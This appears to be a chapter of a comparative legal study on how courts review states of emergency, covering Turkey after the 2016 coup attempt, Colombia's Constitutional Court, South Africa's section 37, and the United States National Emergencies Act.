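After part of the army tried to seize power in July 2016, Turkish judges risked losing their jobs, unlike the British judges who ruled against their government in 2004. Within eleven months the authorities had arrested more than 2,500 judges and prosecutors, including two members of the Constitutional Court. The remaining judges and a commission mostly chosen by ministers could still review individual measures, but only the government and parliament could decide whether the emergency should continue.

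### Seven extensions

More than 250 people died during the coup attempt on the night of 15 to 16 July. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States, whose movement it had designated a terrorist organisation that May.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020) sets out the constitutional rules of the time. The Council of Ministers, chaired by the president, could declare an emergency for up to six months, subject to the National Assembly's approval. The Assembly could lift the emergency, or extend it by up to four months at a time if the Council requested it. The constitution set no limit on the number of extensions and gave the courts no role in them. Ulgen Adadag (2019), in *L’état d’urgence et la Cour Constitutionnelle Turque*, concludes that the constitution concentrated emergency powers in the executive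 and ruled out effective judicial review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2016 | The government declares a three-month emergency, starting the next day |
| 23 July 2016 | Decree-Law 667 orders public bodies to dismiss staff linked to terrorist groups |
| 4 August 2016 | The Constitutional Court dismisses two of its own judges |
| 12 October 2016 | The Constitutional Court refuses to review emergency decrees |
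| 23 January 2017 | The government publishes the decree creating the Inquiry Commission |
| 6 June 2017 | The Strasbourg court sends dismissed officials to the Commission |
| 22 December 2017 | The Commission issues its first decisions |
| 11 January 2018 | The Constitutional Court finds a journalist's detention unlawful, but a lower court refuses to release him |
| 18 July 2018 | The emergency ends after seven extensions |

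The government issued 37 emergency decrees in those two years. Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, put the number of dismissals from public service at 125,678. The dismissed officials could never return. *Turkey’s post-coup dismissals amounted to punishment without due process, legal scholars say* (2026), from the advocacy group Stockholm Center for Freedom, describes an opinion that five Turkish scholars wrote at the request of a dismissed official's lawyer. The scholars found that about 82 per cent of the dismissals came through lists of names attached to decrees, without warning, individual reasons or a chance to reply. By mid-2017 more than 50,000 people were also in jail awaiting trial.

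### The Constitutional Court dismisses two of its judges

Police detained Alparslan Altan and Erdal Tercan, two of the Constitutional Court's seventeen members, less than 24 hours after the coup attempt. Decree-Law 667 then gave the Court a new power to dismiss any member whom an absolute majority considered linked to a terrorist group. *Firing Bench-mates* (Olcay, 2017) describes how the Court used this power against Altan and Tercan, who had five days to reply in writing from detention and denied the allegations. Their colleagues dismissed them unanimously. The Court ruled that a link did not have to be certain, and that the majority's "conviction" was enough without any evidence.

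Olcay argues that the Constitutional Court had no right to use this power, because only the constitution can give it new duties and this one came from a decree. Other public bodies adopted the Court's reading of the decree when they dismissed their own staff. Those employees could eventually complain to the Court, but it had already accepted dismissal without evidence.

It is impossible to know whether the judges acted from fear or because they believed the accusation. They had good reason to be afraid, since 104 members of the Court of Cassation and 41 of the Council of State, Turkey's highest ordinary and administrative courts, had been arrested by June 2017. According to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR finds Turkey violated rights of 5 former judges, prosecutors* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights has since found the detentions of five former judges and prosecutors unlawful,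 holding in three judgments that the authorities had either bypassed legal safeguards or failed to show reasonable suspicion.

### The refusal to review emergency decrees

The constitution allowed emergency decrees only on "matters necessitated by the state of emergency", but Article 148 barred challenges to them before the Constitutional Court. From 1991 the Court had reconciled these provisions by first checking whether a decree was an emergency decree. To qualify, a decree had to concern matters the emergency made necessary, and apply only in the area and for the duration of the emergency. If it failed any of these tests, the Court treated it as an ordinary decree, which it could review.

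In 2016 a petition asked the Turkish Constitutional Court to annul parts of Decree-Laws 668 and 669, arguing that they reorganised institutions and amended ordinary laws in ways that would outlast the emergency. The Court's *Press Release Concerning the Decisions on the Decree Laws* (2016) explains why it refused. Applying its earlier tests would have required it to examine the content of a decree, which it said amounted to the review that Article 148 prohibited. As an example, the Court noted that in 1991 it had found a ban on lawsuits against certain acts of regional governors to be a genuine emergency provision, which it could not review. In 2003 it decided that an identical ban violated the constitution, was therefore not an emergency provision, and could be annulled. The Court said the 2003 reasoning would allow it to review any emergency decree.

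This is a fair criticism of the 2003 ruling, whose reasoning was circular, but it is much less convincing as a criticism of the tests of time and place. The petition's main complaint was about permanent changes to the law, which a court can often identify from a decree's text without deciding whether they are constitutional. The Court checked only that the ministers had followed the procedure for emergency decrees. The government could therefore protect almost any legislation from immediate review by issuing it as an emergency decree.

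Cases could still reach the Court in two ways. Once the Assembly approved a decree, the decree became a statute that the Court could in principle review. Individuals could also complain to the Court that a measure had violated their rights. *The Turkish Constitutional Court During the State of Emergency* (2023), an article by one of the Court's justices, argues that the Court protected rights through these complaints.

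### The Inquiry Commission

It was unclear whether any court could hear the cases of people dismissed by decree. The Turkish Council of Ministers responded with its *Decree-Law on Establishment of the Inquiry Commission* (2017), which created the seven-member Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures. The prime minister chose three members, the justice and interior ministers chose one each, and the council that governs the judiciary chose two. The government therefore chose five of the seven people who would review its decisions.

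The Commission could review only measures that a decree had imposed directly, such as dismissals, closures of associations and broadcasters, and cancelled scholarships. It could not consider whether the emergency was still necessary. Dismissed officials could challenge its decisions in the administrative courts, then apply to the Constitutional Court and finally to the European Court of Human Rights.

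The members took office on 22 May 2017 and issued their first decisions seven months later. According to bianet, a Turkish news site, they received 126,300 applications. Sevencan reported that they had accepted 12,680 and rejected 97,570 by 2 October 2020. About one in nine decided applications had therefore succeeded, and another 16,050 applications were still pending more than four years after the coup attempt.

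Applicants waited a long time for a decision, even though the Commission's seven members issued about 150 every working day. Some 80 rapporteurs prepared the files, but the members could hardly have examined each one closely themselves. Amnesty International's *Purged Beyond Return* (2018), which reviewed a sample of decisions, found that the Commission lacked independence, relied on weak evidence and did not let people effectively rebut the allegations. The Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Comprehensive Report on Turkey’s Inquiry Commission on State of Emergency Measures* (2019) adds that much of the evidence came from intelligence, confidential witnesses or unverifiable information from applicants' "social circles".

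### Why Strasbourg sent applicants to the Commission

Gökhan Köksal, a primary school teacher, lost his job through a decree that dismissed more than 50,000 civil servants. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights before the Commission existed. Applicants must normally exhaust the remedies in their own country first, and the Court usually judges this by what was available when they applied. *Köksal v. Turkey (dec.)* (2017) made an exception because the Commission was meant to resolve a large-scale problem. The Court rejected the application and told Köksal to go to the Commission, which had been in office for fifteen days and had not yet decided any cases.

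There were good reasons for this. The Strasbourg court could not easily have examined the evidence against tens of thousands of people. The Commission could obtain their personnel files, and its decisions could be appealed in court. Gönenç suggests in *What Would the European Court of Human Right’s Köksal vs. Turkey Decision* that the Court may have wanted to reduce its workload or give Turkey time to correct its mistakes. The Court also reserved the right to reconsider whether the remedy worked in practice, and said Turkey would then have to prove it did.

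Turkish Minute reports that critics say the decision delayed access to Strasbourg without giving people an effective remedy. Events have largely supported them. The Court did not put questions to Turkey about the dismissals of 23 people in *Candar and Others* until June 2026, almost ten years after the coup attempt. It had introduced special procedures that January for a possible influx of such cases. The Court could have reduced the delay by giving Turkey a deadline to show that the Commission worked.

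The decision also helped the government defend the Commission. The Commission said in its 2020 report that both the Constitutional Court and the Strasbourg court recognised it as effective, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey's emergency state body settles 89% of inquiries*. In *Köksal*, the Strasbourg court had found only that the remedy was accessible in principle and had left open whether it would be effective.

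### A court ruling that lower courts refused to obey

Mehmet Hasan Altan, an economics professor and journalist, presented a political discussion programme on a television channel that the government closed by decree. Police arrested him in September 2016 on suspicion of links to the Gülen movement's media wing. He applied to the Constitutional Court, which took fourteen months to decide his case. On 11 January 2018 it held that there was no strong evidence against him, and that even an emergency could not justify detaining someone without such evidence.

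Two criminal courts in Istanbul refused to release him. They said the Constitutional Court had no right to assess the evidence, although the constitution makes that court's judgments binding on every other court. In February one of the two criminal courts sentenced him to life imprisonment for trying to overthrow the constitutional order.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the application by the journalist Mehmet Hasan Altan* (2018) reports that the court found violations of Altan's rights to liberty and freedom of expression, each by six votes to one. It held that keeping him in detention after a final and binding judgment was unlawful. One of the seven judges, Ergün Ergül, was a temporary member appointed by Turkey. MLSA's *European court finds Turkey violated rights of journalists* notes that Ergül recorded a reservation and was still a senior official in Turkey's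 justice ministry.

In *Altan*, Strasbourg agreed with the Constitutional Court that the coup attempt had threatened the life of the nation. That was hard to dispute for July 2016, but it did not establish that the threat still existed when Altan was in prison in 2018. Strasbourg did not apply a stricter test to reflect the declining emergency until *Baş*, two years later. In *Altan* it also continued to treat an application to the Constitutional Court as an effective remedy, despite "serious doubts" after the Istanbul courts' refusal.

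In April 2018, the president of the Constitutional Court publicly insisted that its rulings were binding. Another journalist, Şahin Alpay, had left prison the month before, only after the Court had ruled in his favour twice. A court later acquitted Altan at a retrial, according to The New Turkey.

Courts continued to defy the Constitutional Court after the emergency. In 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled twice in favour of Can Atalay, a lawyer elected to parliament while in prison over the Gezi Park case, and the Court of Cassation refused to apply either ruling. EconoTimes' *European Court Orders Türkiye to Release Lawmaker Can Atalay* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ordered his immediate release and told Turkey to ensure that Constitutional Court rulings are carried out. That judgment is not yet final.

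### *Pişkin*: courts that did not examine the evidence

Hamit Pişkin worked for a public development agency in Ankara. Its board dismissed him and five colleagues three days after the government published Decree-Law 667. His notice cited the decree and gave no other reason. Because he was dismissed by his employer and not through a list attached to a decree, he could go directly to a labour court.

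The court heard two of Pişkin's colleagues, who knew of no link between him and the Gülen movement. It rejected his claim the same day, ruling that the board had the power to dismiss staff and had acted under the decree. It did not ask whether any evidence linked him to the movement. Two higher courts upheld the dismissal, and in May 2018 the Constitutional Court rejected his complaint. Four months later, prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation of Pişkin and 94 other people for lack of evidence.

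In December 2020 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an emergency could justify a simplified dismissal procedure, but held that the courts still had to examine the case properly. Decree-Law 667 had left the Turkish courts full power to review the dismissal, but they had chosen not to use it. Judge Pauliine Koskelo agreed with the result but thought the Court should also have examined more strictly whether the decree met the Convention's standards for a law, according to Strasbourg Observers (2021).

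Turkey complied in Pişkin's own case. The Council of Europe's *Pişkin v. Türkiye* (2025) records that the Turkish courts reheard the case, found the dismissal invalid and awarded him compensation for lost income. He returned to work in March 2023, more than six and a half years after the board's decision. Other employees benefited too. In July 2020, before the Strasbourg judgment, the Constitutional Court had found in two cases that lower courts had failed to check whether the dismissal had a valid reason. Turkey later submitted 19 rulings as evidence that its courts were examining such cases in depth. The Council of Europe's secretariat welcomed them but wanted figures for all the dismissals, since there was no official count of people in Pişkin's position.

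People convicted of terrorism over alleged links to the movement have fared much worse. By December 2026 the Turkish courts had reopened 1,499 cases after Strasbourg rulings, but only 24 had ended in final acquittals, according to government figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026).

### Turkey's defence and the end of the emergency

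The government argued that it had to remove people loyal to the group behind the coup attempt from public institutions and stop the group from using public resources. Its fear had some basis, because the plotters were themselves soldiers. Hearing each suspect's case first might have left some of them in sensitive posts for months. But the government could have suspended people while it investigated, and the danger of another coup does not explain why a dismissed teacher could never work for the state again.

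In its reply to *Pişkin*, Turkey blamed the violation on the exceptional conditions after the coup attempt and on how judges had applied the law, and denied a structural problem. The decree's wording supports the point about judges, since it allowed judicial review. But the government had arrested thousands of judges and prosecutors, which may help explain why those who remained were reluctant to question dismissals.

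The emergency ended on 18 July 2018 because the government did not seek an eighth extension. No court or commission had found that the danger had passed. As in France the year before, parts of the emergency regime then continued under ordinary law. The human rights organisations TLSP, Amnesty International and ICJ (2022) argue that this made emergency measures effectively permanent. The simplified dismissal procedure remained in force until July 2022, so for four years after the emergency public employees could still lose their jobs without being given individual reasons.

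## Colombia: automatic review by the Constitutional Court

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews every emergency decree and the declaration behind it, even if no one files a complaint. The Turkish Constitutional Court, by contrast, refused in 2016 to examine the content of emergency decrees. The Colombian court can also annul a declaration outright, and has annulled declarations by Presidents César Gaviria, Ernesto Samper and Gustavo Petro, among others. None of the courts in the earlier cases has as much power over the emergency itself. But the Colombian court often rules when the emergency is nearly over or has already ended.

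### Three states of exception

Before 1991, Colombian presidents relied on the "state of siege", which had no time limit. García Villegas and Uprimny (2005), in *¿Controlando la excepcionalidad permanente en Colombia?*, calculate that the country was under a state of siege for more than thirty of the years from 1949 to 1991. In May 1965, for example, the government declared one to control a student demonstration in Medellín. The demonstration soon ended, but the state of siege lasted another three and a half years.

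The 1991 constitution replaced the state of siege with three "states of exception".

| | External war (Article 212) | Internal commotion (Article 213) | Economic, social and ecological emergency (Article 215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | War with another state | Serious disturbance of public order | Other sudden events that gravely disrupt economic, social or ecological life, or a public calamity |
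| Time limit | None fixed | 90 days, with two extensions of 90 days | 30 days at a time, and 90 days in a calendar year |
| Role of the legislature | The Senate authorises the war, unless the president must repel an attack | The Senate must consent to the second extension | Congress examines the government's report and can repeal or amend the decrees |

The state of internal commotion replaced the state of siege. It can last at most 270 days, and the Senate must approve the last 90. The president may then declare a new one, but the court reviews that declaration too. The constitution also bans military trials of civilians, which the Supreme Court had allowed from 1965 to 1987.

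### How the review works

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-075 de 2026* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The government must send each decree to the court the day after issuing it. If it does not, the court takes up the decree on its own initiative.
2. One judge gathers evidence. Any citizen may defend or attack the decree, and the procurator general, an independent official, gives an opinion.
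3. The full court issues a final ruling on both the form of the decree and its substance.

Article 242 of the constitution gives the court twenty days to decide instead of the usual sixty, but the twenty days begin only after the earlier steps. The court still starts work at once. In France, an Article 16 emergency must reach its sixtieth day before the Constitutional Council is required to examine whether it continues.

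The court has nine judges, who serve a single eight-year term. The Senate elects them from shortlists of three candidates. The president draws up the shortlists for three seats, and the two other high courts draw up the rest.

### From checking signatures to checking facts

Until 1991 the Supreme Court reviewed emergency decrees but treated the declaration of an emergency as a political act. It checked that the president and all the ministers had signed the declaration, but never examined whether the crisis was serious enough to justify it. In C-004 of 1992, its first ruling on a declaration, the new Constitutional Court decided to review the facts as well.

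The government declared a social emergency in February 1992 so that it could raise police pay and avert a strike. The court held that the government had to prove the facts and show that its ordinary powers were insufficient, and that it had only limited latitude in judging how serious the facts were. The court upheld the declaration. Judge Ciro Angarita dissented, pointing out that it was unclear whether there had been a real threat of a strike, or whether a strike would have caused a crisis. The government could also have asked Congress for more money.

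The court has since developed these requirements into a test with three parts. A declaration of economic emergency must pass all of them:

- **The facts.** The events must be real and of the right type for the state of exception declared. They must also be sudden and extraordinary. A chronic problem does not qualify unless something unexpected has made it worse.
- **Their gravity.** The disruption must be serious and imminent. The president has considerable latitude on this point, and the court intervenes only if his assessment is arbitrary or manifestly wrong.
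- **Ordinary powers.** The court asks whether other measures existed, whether the government used them and whether they were inadequate. It is stricter if the government helped to cause the crisis.

At first the court applied its test leniently and upheld all four declarations of 1992. One, in November, cited guerrilla attacks and a general increase in violence. In *Sentencia C-031/93* (1993), the court denied that such violence was a "normal abnormality" that Colombia had to live with, and accepted it as grounds for declaring a state of internal commotion.

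In August 1995 Samper declared internal commotion for similar reasons, and this time the court annulled the declaration by five votes to four. The majority considered the violence a long-standing problem that the government should address with its ordinary powers. Two weeks after the ruling, gunmen killed Álvaro Gómez Hurtado, a prominent politician, and Samper declared internal commotion again. The new decree repeated the reasons the court had rejected and added the murder.

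García Villegas and Uprimny explain that another annulment would probably have led to a constitutional amendment removing the court's power to review the facts, while full approval would have made the court look inconsistent and weak. The court annulled only the part of the declaration that relied on the old reasons, and accepted that the murder and threats against other politicians were new facts that justified an emergency. Samper's government proposed the amendment anyway, without success. The ruling was probably also right on the merits, since a political assassination is the kind of sudden event the test requires. But it meant that the government had emergency powers again within about two weeks.

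### The second extension of Uribe's emergency

The court also reviews extensions, as it confirmed in *Sentencia C-063/03* (2003). These reviews are the closest Colombia comes to continuance review. President Álvaro Uribe declared a state of internal commotion on 11 August 2002, four days after taking office. *Decreto 1837 de 2002* (2002) said that attacks on defenceless citizens were becoming more frequent and ruthless. The court upheld most of the declaration. Uribe extended the emergency in November and again on 5 February 2003, the second time with the Senate's consent.

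The court annulled the second extension on 29 April. According to the headnotes to *Sentencia C-327/03* (2003), it did so because the first extension had not yet ended, and a decision to extend must rest on an analysis close in time to the actual circumstances. During the case, the court had ordered the president of the Senate to produce Uribe's request for consent, according to the official text, *Sentencia 327 de 2003* (2003). A separate opinion by one judge, published by the Corte Constitucional, quotes a passage of the ruling in which the court undertook to check whether the Senate had consented before the decree, but not to review the Senate's reasons.

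The court objected, with good reason, to the timing of the extension; it did not find that the guerrillas had become less dangerous. A legislature that approves an extension long before the powers are due to lapse is predicting that the emergency will continue, and it cannot take account of what happens in the meantime.

An earlier ruling on a second extension was much more favourable to the government. In *Sentencia C-328/96* (1996), the court upheld Samper's second extension of his emergency, made in April 1996. It reasoned that it had been impossible in April to measure how well the emergency measures were working, so the government needed more time to achieve its aims. This treats uncertainty about whether the powers are working as a reason to keep them, and a government could make the same argument about almost any recent measure.

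### Time under emergency before and after 1991

García Villegas and Uprimny counted the months that Colombia spent under a state of siege or internal commotion. They left out economic emergencies, which have done less harm to civil liberties.

| Period | Months under emergency | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1970 | 48.5 | 33.7% |
| 1970–1991 | 206 | 82.1% |
| 1991–2002 | 23.6 | 17.5% |

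They attribute the fall mainly to the court, because the violence did not decrease after 1991 and if anything grew worse. But their figures for individual presidents suggest that the time limits in the new constitution also had a large effect. President Virgilio Barco governed under a state of siege for his entire term, from 1986 to 1990. Under the new limits, no single declaration of internal commotion could have lasted that long, even without a court. Under Gaviria, the share fell from 100 per cent before the new constitution to 39.5 per cent after it, even though the court did not annul any of his declarations until 1994, the last year of his term.

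The court's effect is easier to see under Samper, because the court annulled the emergency of August 1995 after two months. The study counts nine months of emergency under Samper, or 18.8 per cent of his term. The second emergency alone lasted nine months with both extensions, so the count seems to omit the two months before the annulment. Including them would raise the share to about 23 per cent.

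Samper's successor, Andrés Pastrana, never declared internal commotion. García Villegas and Uprimny see this as a sign of the court's influence, since Pastrana faced serious violence. But he spent most of his term negotiating with the FARC, the largest guerrilla group, and may have had political reasons to avoid an emergency.

Umaña Hernández and Rivas-Ramírez argue that exceptional powers remain common in Colombia, partly because governments can obtain them through legal forms that escape constitutional review. García Villegas and Uprimny write that as the law restricted emergency powers, some soldiers and officials turned to illegal violence instead. The time limits probably ended the permanent emergency, and the court made it harder for presidents to evade those limits by declaring new emergencies for the same reasons, but the figures do not show that Colombians were safer from abuse.

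### Petro's emergencies

In January 2025 Petro declared a state of internal commotion in Catatumbo, a region on the Venezuelan border where fighting between armed groups had driven tens of thousands of people from their homes. The court upheld the declaration only in part. It accepted the sudden escalation and the displacement as grounds, but not long-standing problems such as coca growing and poverty. In other rulings that year it annulled emergency decrees because some ministers had not signed them.

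The next dispute arose after Congress refused to pass tax bills meant to raise 12 trillion pesos for 2025 and 16.3 trillion for 2026. On 22 December 2025 Petro declared a thirty-day economic emergency and then imposed taxes by decree. The declaration cited eight facts, including the failed bills, the cost of health care, unpaid court judgments, flooding and attacks by armed groups.

On 29 January 2026 the court suspended the declaration until it could give a final ruling. The thirty days had already passed, but the taxes were still in force, so without the suspension the government could have collected and spent the money before the court decided. *Comunicado 01* (2026) names two dissenters, Héctor Carvajal and Vladimir Fernández, who had both joined the court from shortlists Petro drew up.

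The court annulled the declaration on 9 April, by six votes to two according to an El Tiempo report in CIJUF's *Boletín Tributario* (2026). Ten experts gave evidence at the court's request, and most of the evidence the court summarised described the budget problems as chronic and foreseeable. One expert said that the treasury's cash position had improved by January. The procurator general would have upheld the declaration for health spending only, because the court had recently ordered the government to increase that spending. The court replied that this duty dated from a 2008 ruling, and that failing to obey a repeated order was not a sudden event. It also held that any government proposing a tax must expect that Congress may reject it, and that the attacks by armed groups could justify only a state of internal commotion. None of the eight facts passed the first part of the test, so the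 court did not consider the other two parts.

The Constitutional Court explained in a separate ruling that the tax decree fell too, because the declaration authorising it was no longer in force. According to The Rio Times, Petro responded, "They want to strangle us because we are a different government".

The suspension was controversial because the constitution does not expressly allow it. The court had earlier struck down an attempt to include provisional suspension in the law on states of exception, ruling that such a power needed explicit constitutional authority. *El ocaso del principio de legalidad*, in Sur, calls the suspension arbitrary and without legal basis. Guerrero Pérez (2026), a former president of the court, defends it in *The Colombian Constitutional Court Taming Presidential Power* as the only way to keep the final ruling from becoming meaningless. The timing of earlier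 rulings supports this argument.

| Decree | Permitted length | Days from decree to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samper's declaration, August 1995 | 90 days | 63 | Annulled |
| Samper's second extension, April 1996 | 90 days | 87 | Upheld |
| Uribe's second extension, February 2003 | 90 days | 83 | Annulled |
| Petro's declaration, December 2025 | 30 days | 108 | Annulled |

Annulling Uribe's second extension therefore shortened the emergency by only about a week. A power to suspend decrees would make the review much more effective, but it would also let the court stop an emergency before hearing all the evidence. Guerrero Pérez accepts that the more the court expands its powers, the more its independence needs protection.

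The court's holidays had also delayed its review of Petro's December emergency declaration. Semana's *Estados de excepción le pone límites a la vacancia judicial* (2026) reported in September that states of emergency would now limit those holidays.

The court partly upheld another emergency, which Petro declared in February 2026 after floods in the north of the country. Barros (2026), in *La Corte Constitucional se prepara para decidir sobre la emergencia económica*, reported that the judges had debated a draft ruling for a month and had until 25 June to decide. They upheld the declaration on 24 June, by eight votes to one according to Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional avala parcialmente decreto de emergencia económica por ola invernal* (2026). But they restricted it to 181 municipalities that the disaster agency had reported as at risk, according to Trujillo Velásquez (2026) in *Sala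 Plena de la Corte Constitucional avaló emergencia declarada en febrero*.

In November the court upheld an emergency that Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, had declared after an earthquake. It again set limits. Martínez (2026) reported in *Corte Constitucional avaló el Estado de Emergencia Económica decretado por el Gobierno* that the finance ministry had twenty working days to establish how much money the response required. Unlike the budget deficit, both disasters were sudden events that the government could document.

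### Whether the judges are deciding policy

Since 1994, ministers, business associations and leaders of the traditional parties have accused the court of government by judges. The constitution makes the president responsible for public order, and the critics say the court deprives him of the means to restore it. Some of them blame the court for prolonging the violence. Uribe repeatedly proposed ending the court's power to review the facts behind an emergency declaration.

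The court's record gives the critics some support. The court accepted the threatened release of dangerous prisoners as a ground for internal commotion in 1992 but rejected it in 1994, and its rulings on guerrilla violence in 1992 and 1995 differed just as much. Its defenders answer that the facts were different and that 1992 was a transitional year under a new constitution. But even scholars who sympathise with the court complain that its rulings are hard to predict. Judges have a great deal of discretion in distinguishing a chronic problem from a sudden deterioration, because most Colombian crises involve both.

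The court replies that it leaves the president considerable latitude in assessing the gravity of a crisis, where political judgement matters most. Evidence can help to establish whether an event happened, whether it was new and whether the government had other powers. Under *Sentencia C-1024/02* (2002), internal commotion requires facts that exist independently of the president's judgement and that others can verify. García Villegas and Uprimny found no data establishing a clear link between the court's review and worse violence. They also point out that violence continued in the decades before 1991, when presidents could declare emergencies almost freely.

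Judges can also be too lenient. In *Facultades extraordinarias del presidente de la República y control judicial*, Cajas Sarria and Sarmiento Erazo argue that Colombian courts relaxed their review during the Covid-19 pandemic, allowing the president to gain power and Congress to lose it. Automatic review ensures that the court considers an emergency, but the judges may still be less strict when they share the government's fear.

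### South Africa's section 37

Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution gives courts a power comparable to Colombia's review of the facts, although García Villegas and Uprimny call Colombia's review unique. Any competent court may rule on the validity of a declaration of emergency, of any extension, and of any law or action that follows from it. The declaration must be necessary to restore peace and order, so a court can consider more than whether the government followed procedure. Unlike in Colombia, courts review a declaration only if somebody brings a case. The National Assembly can extend an emergency by up to three months at a time. No government has yet declared an emergency under section 37, so nobody knows how strictly the courts would apply it. For Covid-19 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend this one month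 at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and it lasted just over two years.

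## The United States: courts that seldom ask whether an emergency exists

In the United States, the president declares a national emergency and decides each year whether to renew it. Unlike in Colombia, where the Constitutional Court automatically reviews such declarations, no American court does so. American judges have become more willing to rule that an emergency statute does not grant the power a president claims, but they have avoided deciding whether the emergency is real. A president can therefore lose in court and still keep the emergency in force, as happened with import tariffs in 2026.

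### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 began as an attempt to end a permanent emergency. Glass (2025) recounts in *Partisan Emergencies* that in the early 1970s the Senate set up a committee to end the one emergency Congress knew about, and the committee found that there were four. The committee reported that emergency statutes gave the president enough power to "rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes".

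A declaration gives the president no powers by itself. It activates provisions in other statutes, nearly 150 in all. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one that waives laws on disposing of garbage at sea. The Act of 1976 set out a procedure:

1. The president publishes the declaration and names the statutes he intends to use.
2. He reports to Congress every six months on what the emergency has cost.
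3. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it.
4. Congress meets every six months to consider a vote on ending it.
5. Congress could end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both houses but no presidential signature.

The Act does not define a national emergency. An early draft let the president declare one when he found it essential to the country's defence, safety or well-being. A Senate committee removed this wording as too broad and relied on the other statutes to define the term, but these are often just as loose. The Stafford Act, which covers disaster relief, lets the president determine whether a situation requires federal help. A president who answered calls to declare an AI emergency would not have to meet any general definition.

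The concurrent resolution was the main check on the president for seven years, until *INS v. Chadha* (1983). That case concerned a House vote to overturn an official decision that let an immigrant stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, because Congress must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives.

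Congress has also neglected the meetings it is supposed to hold every six months, as Cole complained in 2004. Businesses and individuals have argued in court that an emergency should end automatically when Congress fails to meet. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1987, holding that Congress had meant to take on "the burden of acting affirmatively to end an emergency". An emergency therefore lapses within a year unless the president renews it, but presidents can keep renewing it for as long as Congress does nothing.

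### The vetoes of 2019

In February 2019 President Donald Trump declared an emergency on the southern border after Congress refused to pay for a wall there. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, treats this as a break with earlier practice. Her comparison excludes declarations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president restrict trade and finance in response to foreign threats. By her count, presidents had previously made only five other emergency declarations, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. She finds no sudden crisis at the border in 2019.

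Both houses voted to end the border emergency, with support from both parties. Trump vetoed their resolutions in March and October, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. The emergency continued until January 2021, when Joe Biden ended it on his first day as president, calling it unwarranted. By then the Defense Department had spent billions of dollars and signed contracts that outlasted the emergency. Trump declared a new one on the day he returned to office in 2025.

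Congress has ended only one emergency. In early 2023 both houses passed a resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency, and Biden signed it that April.

### Fifty-four emergencies

The United States has 54 national emergencies in force, up from 30 in 2013, according to Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (2026). Counts differ slightly between sources. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. It was still in force more than 46 years later, in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Twenty-five emergencies have lasted at least ten years, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

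The yearly deadline for renewing emergencies has had little effect. In a notice of 2 March 2026, Trump (2026) renewed a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, and explained that it was separate from the one declared in 1979. The second emergency had technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because Barack Obama had renewed it early, just before leaving office, and Trump followed the old schedule when he next renewed it, despite the lapse.

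By early 2025 presidents had declared 87 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, all but eight of them to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. Most of the emergencies in force are the legal basis for a sanctions programme, and few of them change ordinary life in the United States. But presidents now use the same procedure for domestic policy. Chachko counts thirteen declarations in five years that dealt wholly or partly with domestic matters such as immigration, supply chains and trade deficits. Presidents also declare emergencies more often than they used to. From 1981 to January 2025 they averaged about seven declarations per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists eleven from the first seventeen months of Trump's second term.

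### *Chastleton* and *Ludecke*

Two older Supreme Court rulings point in different directions on whether judges may find that an emergency has passed.

During the First World War, so many people moved to Washington to work for the government that housing ran short. Congress imposed rent control in 1919, and the Supreme Court upheld it as a temporary measure. Congress then extended the law twice. In August 1922, the city's rent commission reduced rents in the Chastleton apartment building, and its owners argued that the housing emergency was over.

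In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases". He said courts should respect a declaration by Congress that the emergency continues, but could not ignore an obvious mistake. He noted that the government now needed fewer workers in Washington and that new building had made it easier to find a home. If the only question had been whether the law was still in force in 1924, the Court would have had to rule that it had lapsed. But the commission's order dated from 1922, so the Court sent the case back for a trial judge to determine what conditions were like then.

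*Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) concerned the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney-general ordered the removal of Kurt Ludecke, a German and former Nazi. Ludecke argued that the war was over, but the Court ruled against him five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the power lasted as long as the declared war, even after the fighting stopped. Ending a war, he wrote, was "a political act", which required a treaty, a law or a presidential proclamation. He left open whether a court could ever find that a war existed only on paper, though the dissenters thought this one did. The United States did not formally end its state of war with Germany until 1951.

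The two cases differ mainly in what the law required. Rent control restricted property owners' rights, and the housing shortage made it constitutional. Once the shortage ended, so did the justification, and American courts routinely decide whether a law is constitutional. The Alien Enemies Act instead required a declared war, which is a legal status. Frankfurter read the act as letting the president keep the power until somebody formally ended that status, however peaceful Germany had become.

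The evidence differed too. A trial judge can learn from witnesses and public records how hard it was to rent an apartment in Washington. Deciding whether enemy citizens were still dangerous after a war would have required a judge to assess intelligence and diplomacy, which Frankfurter thought judges were not competent to do.

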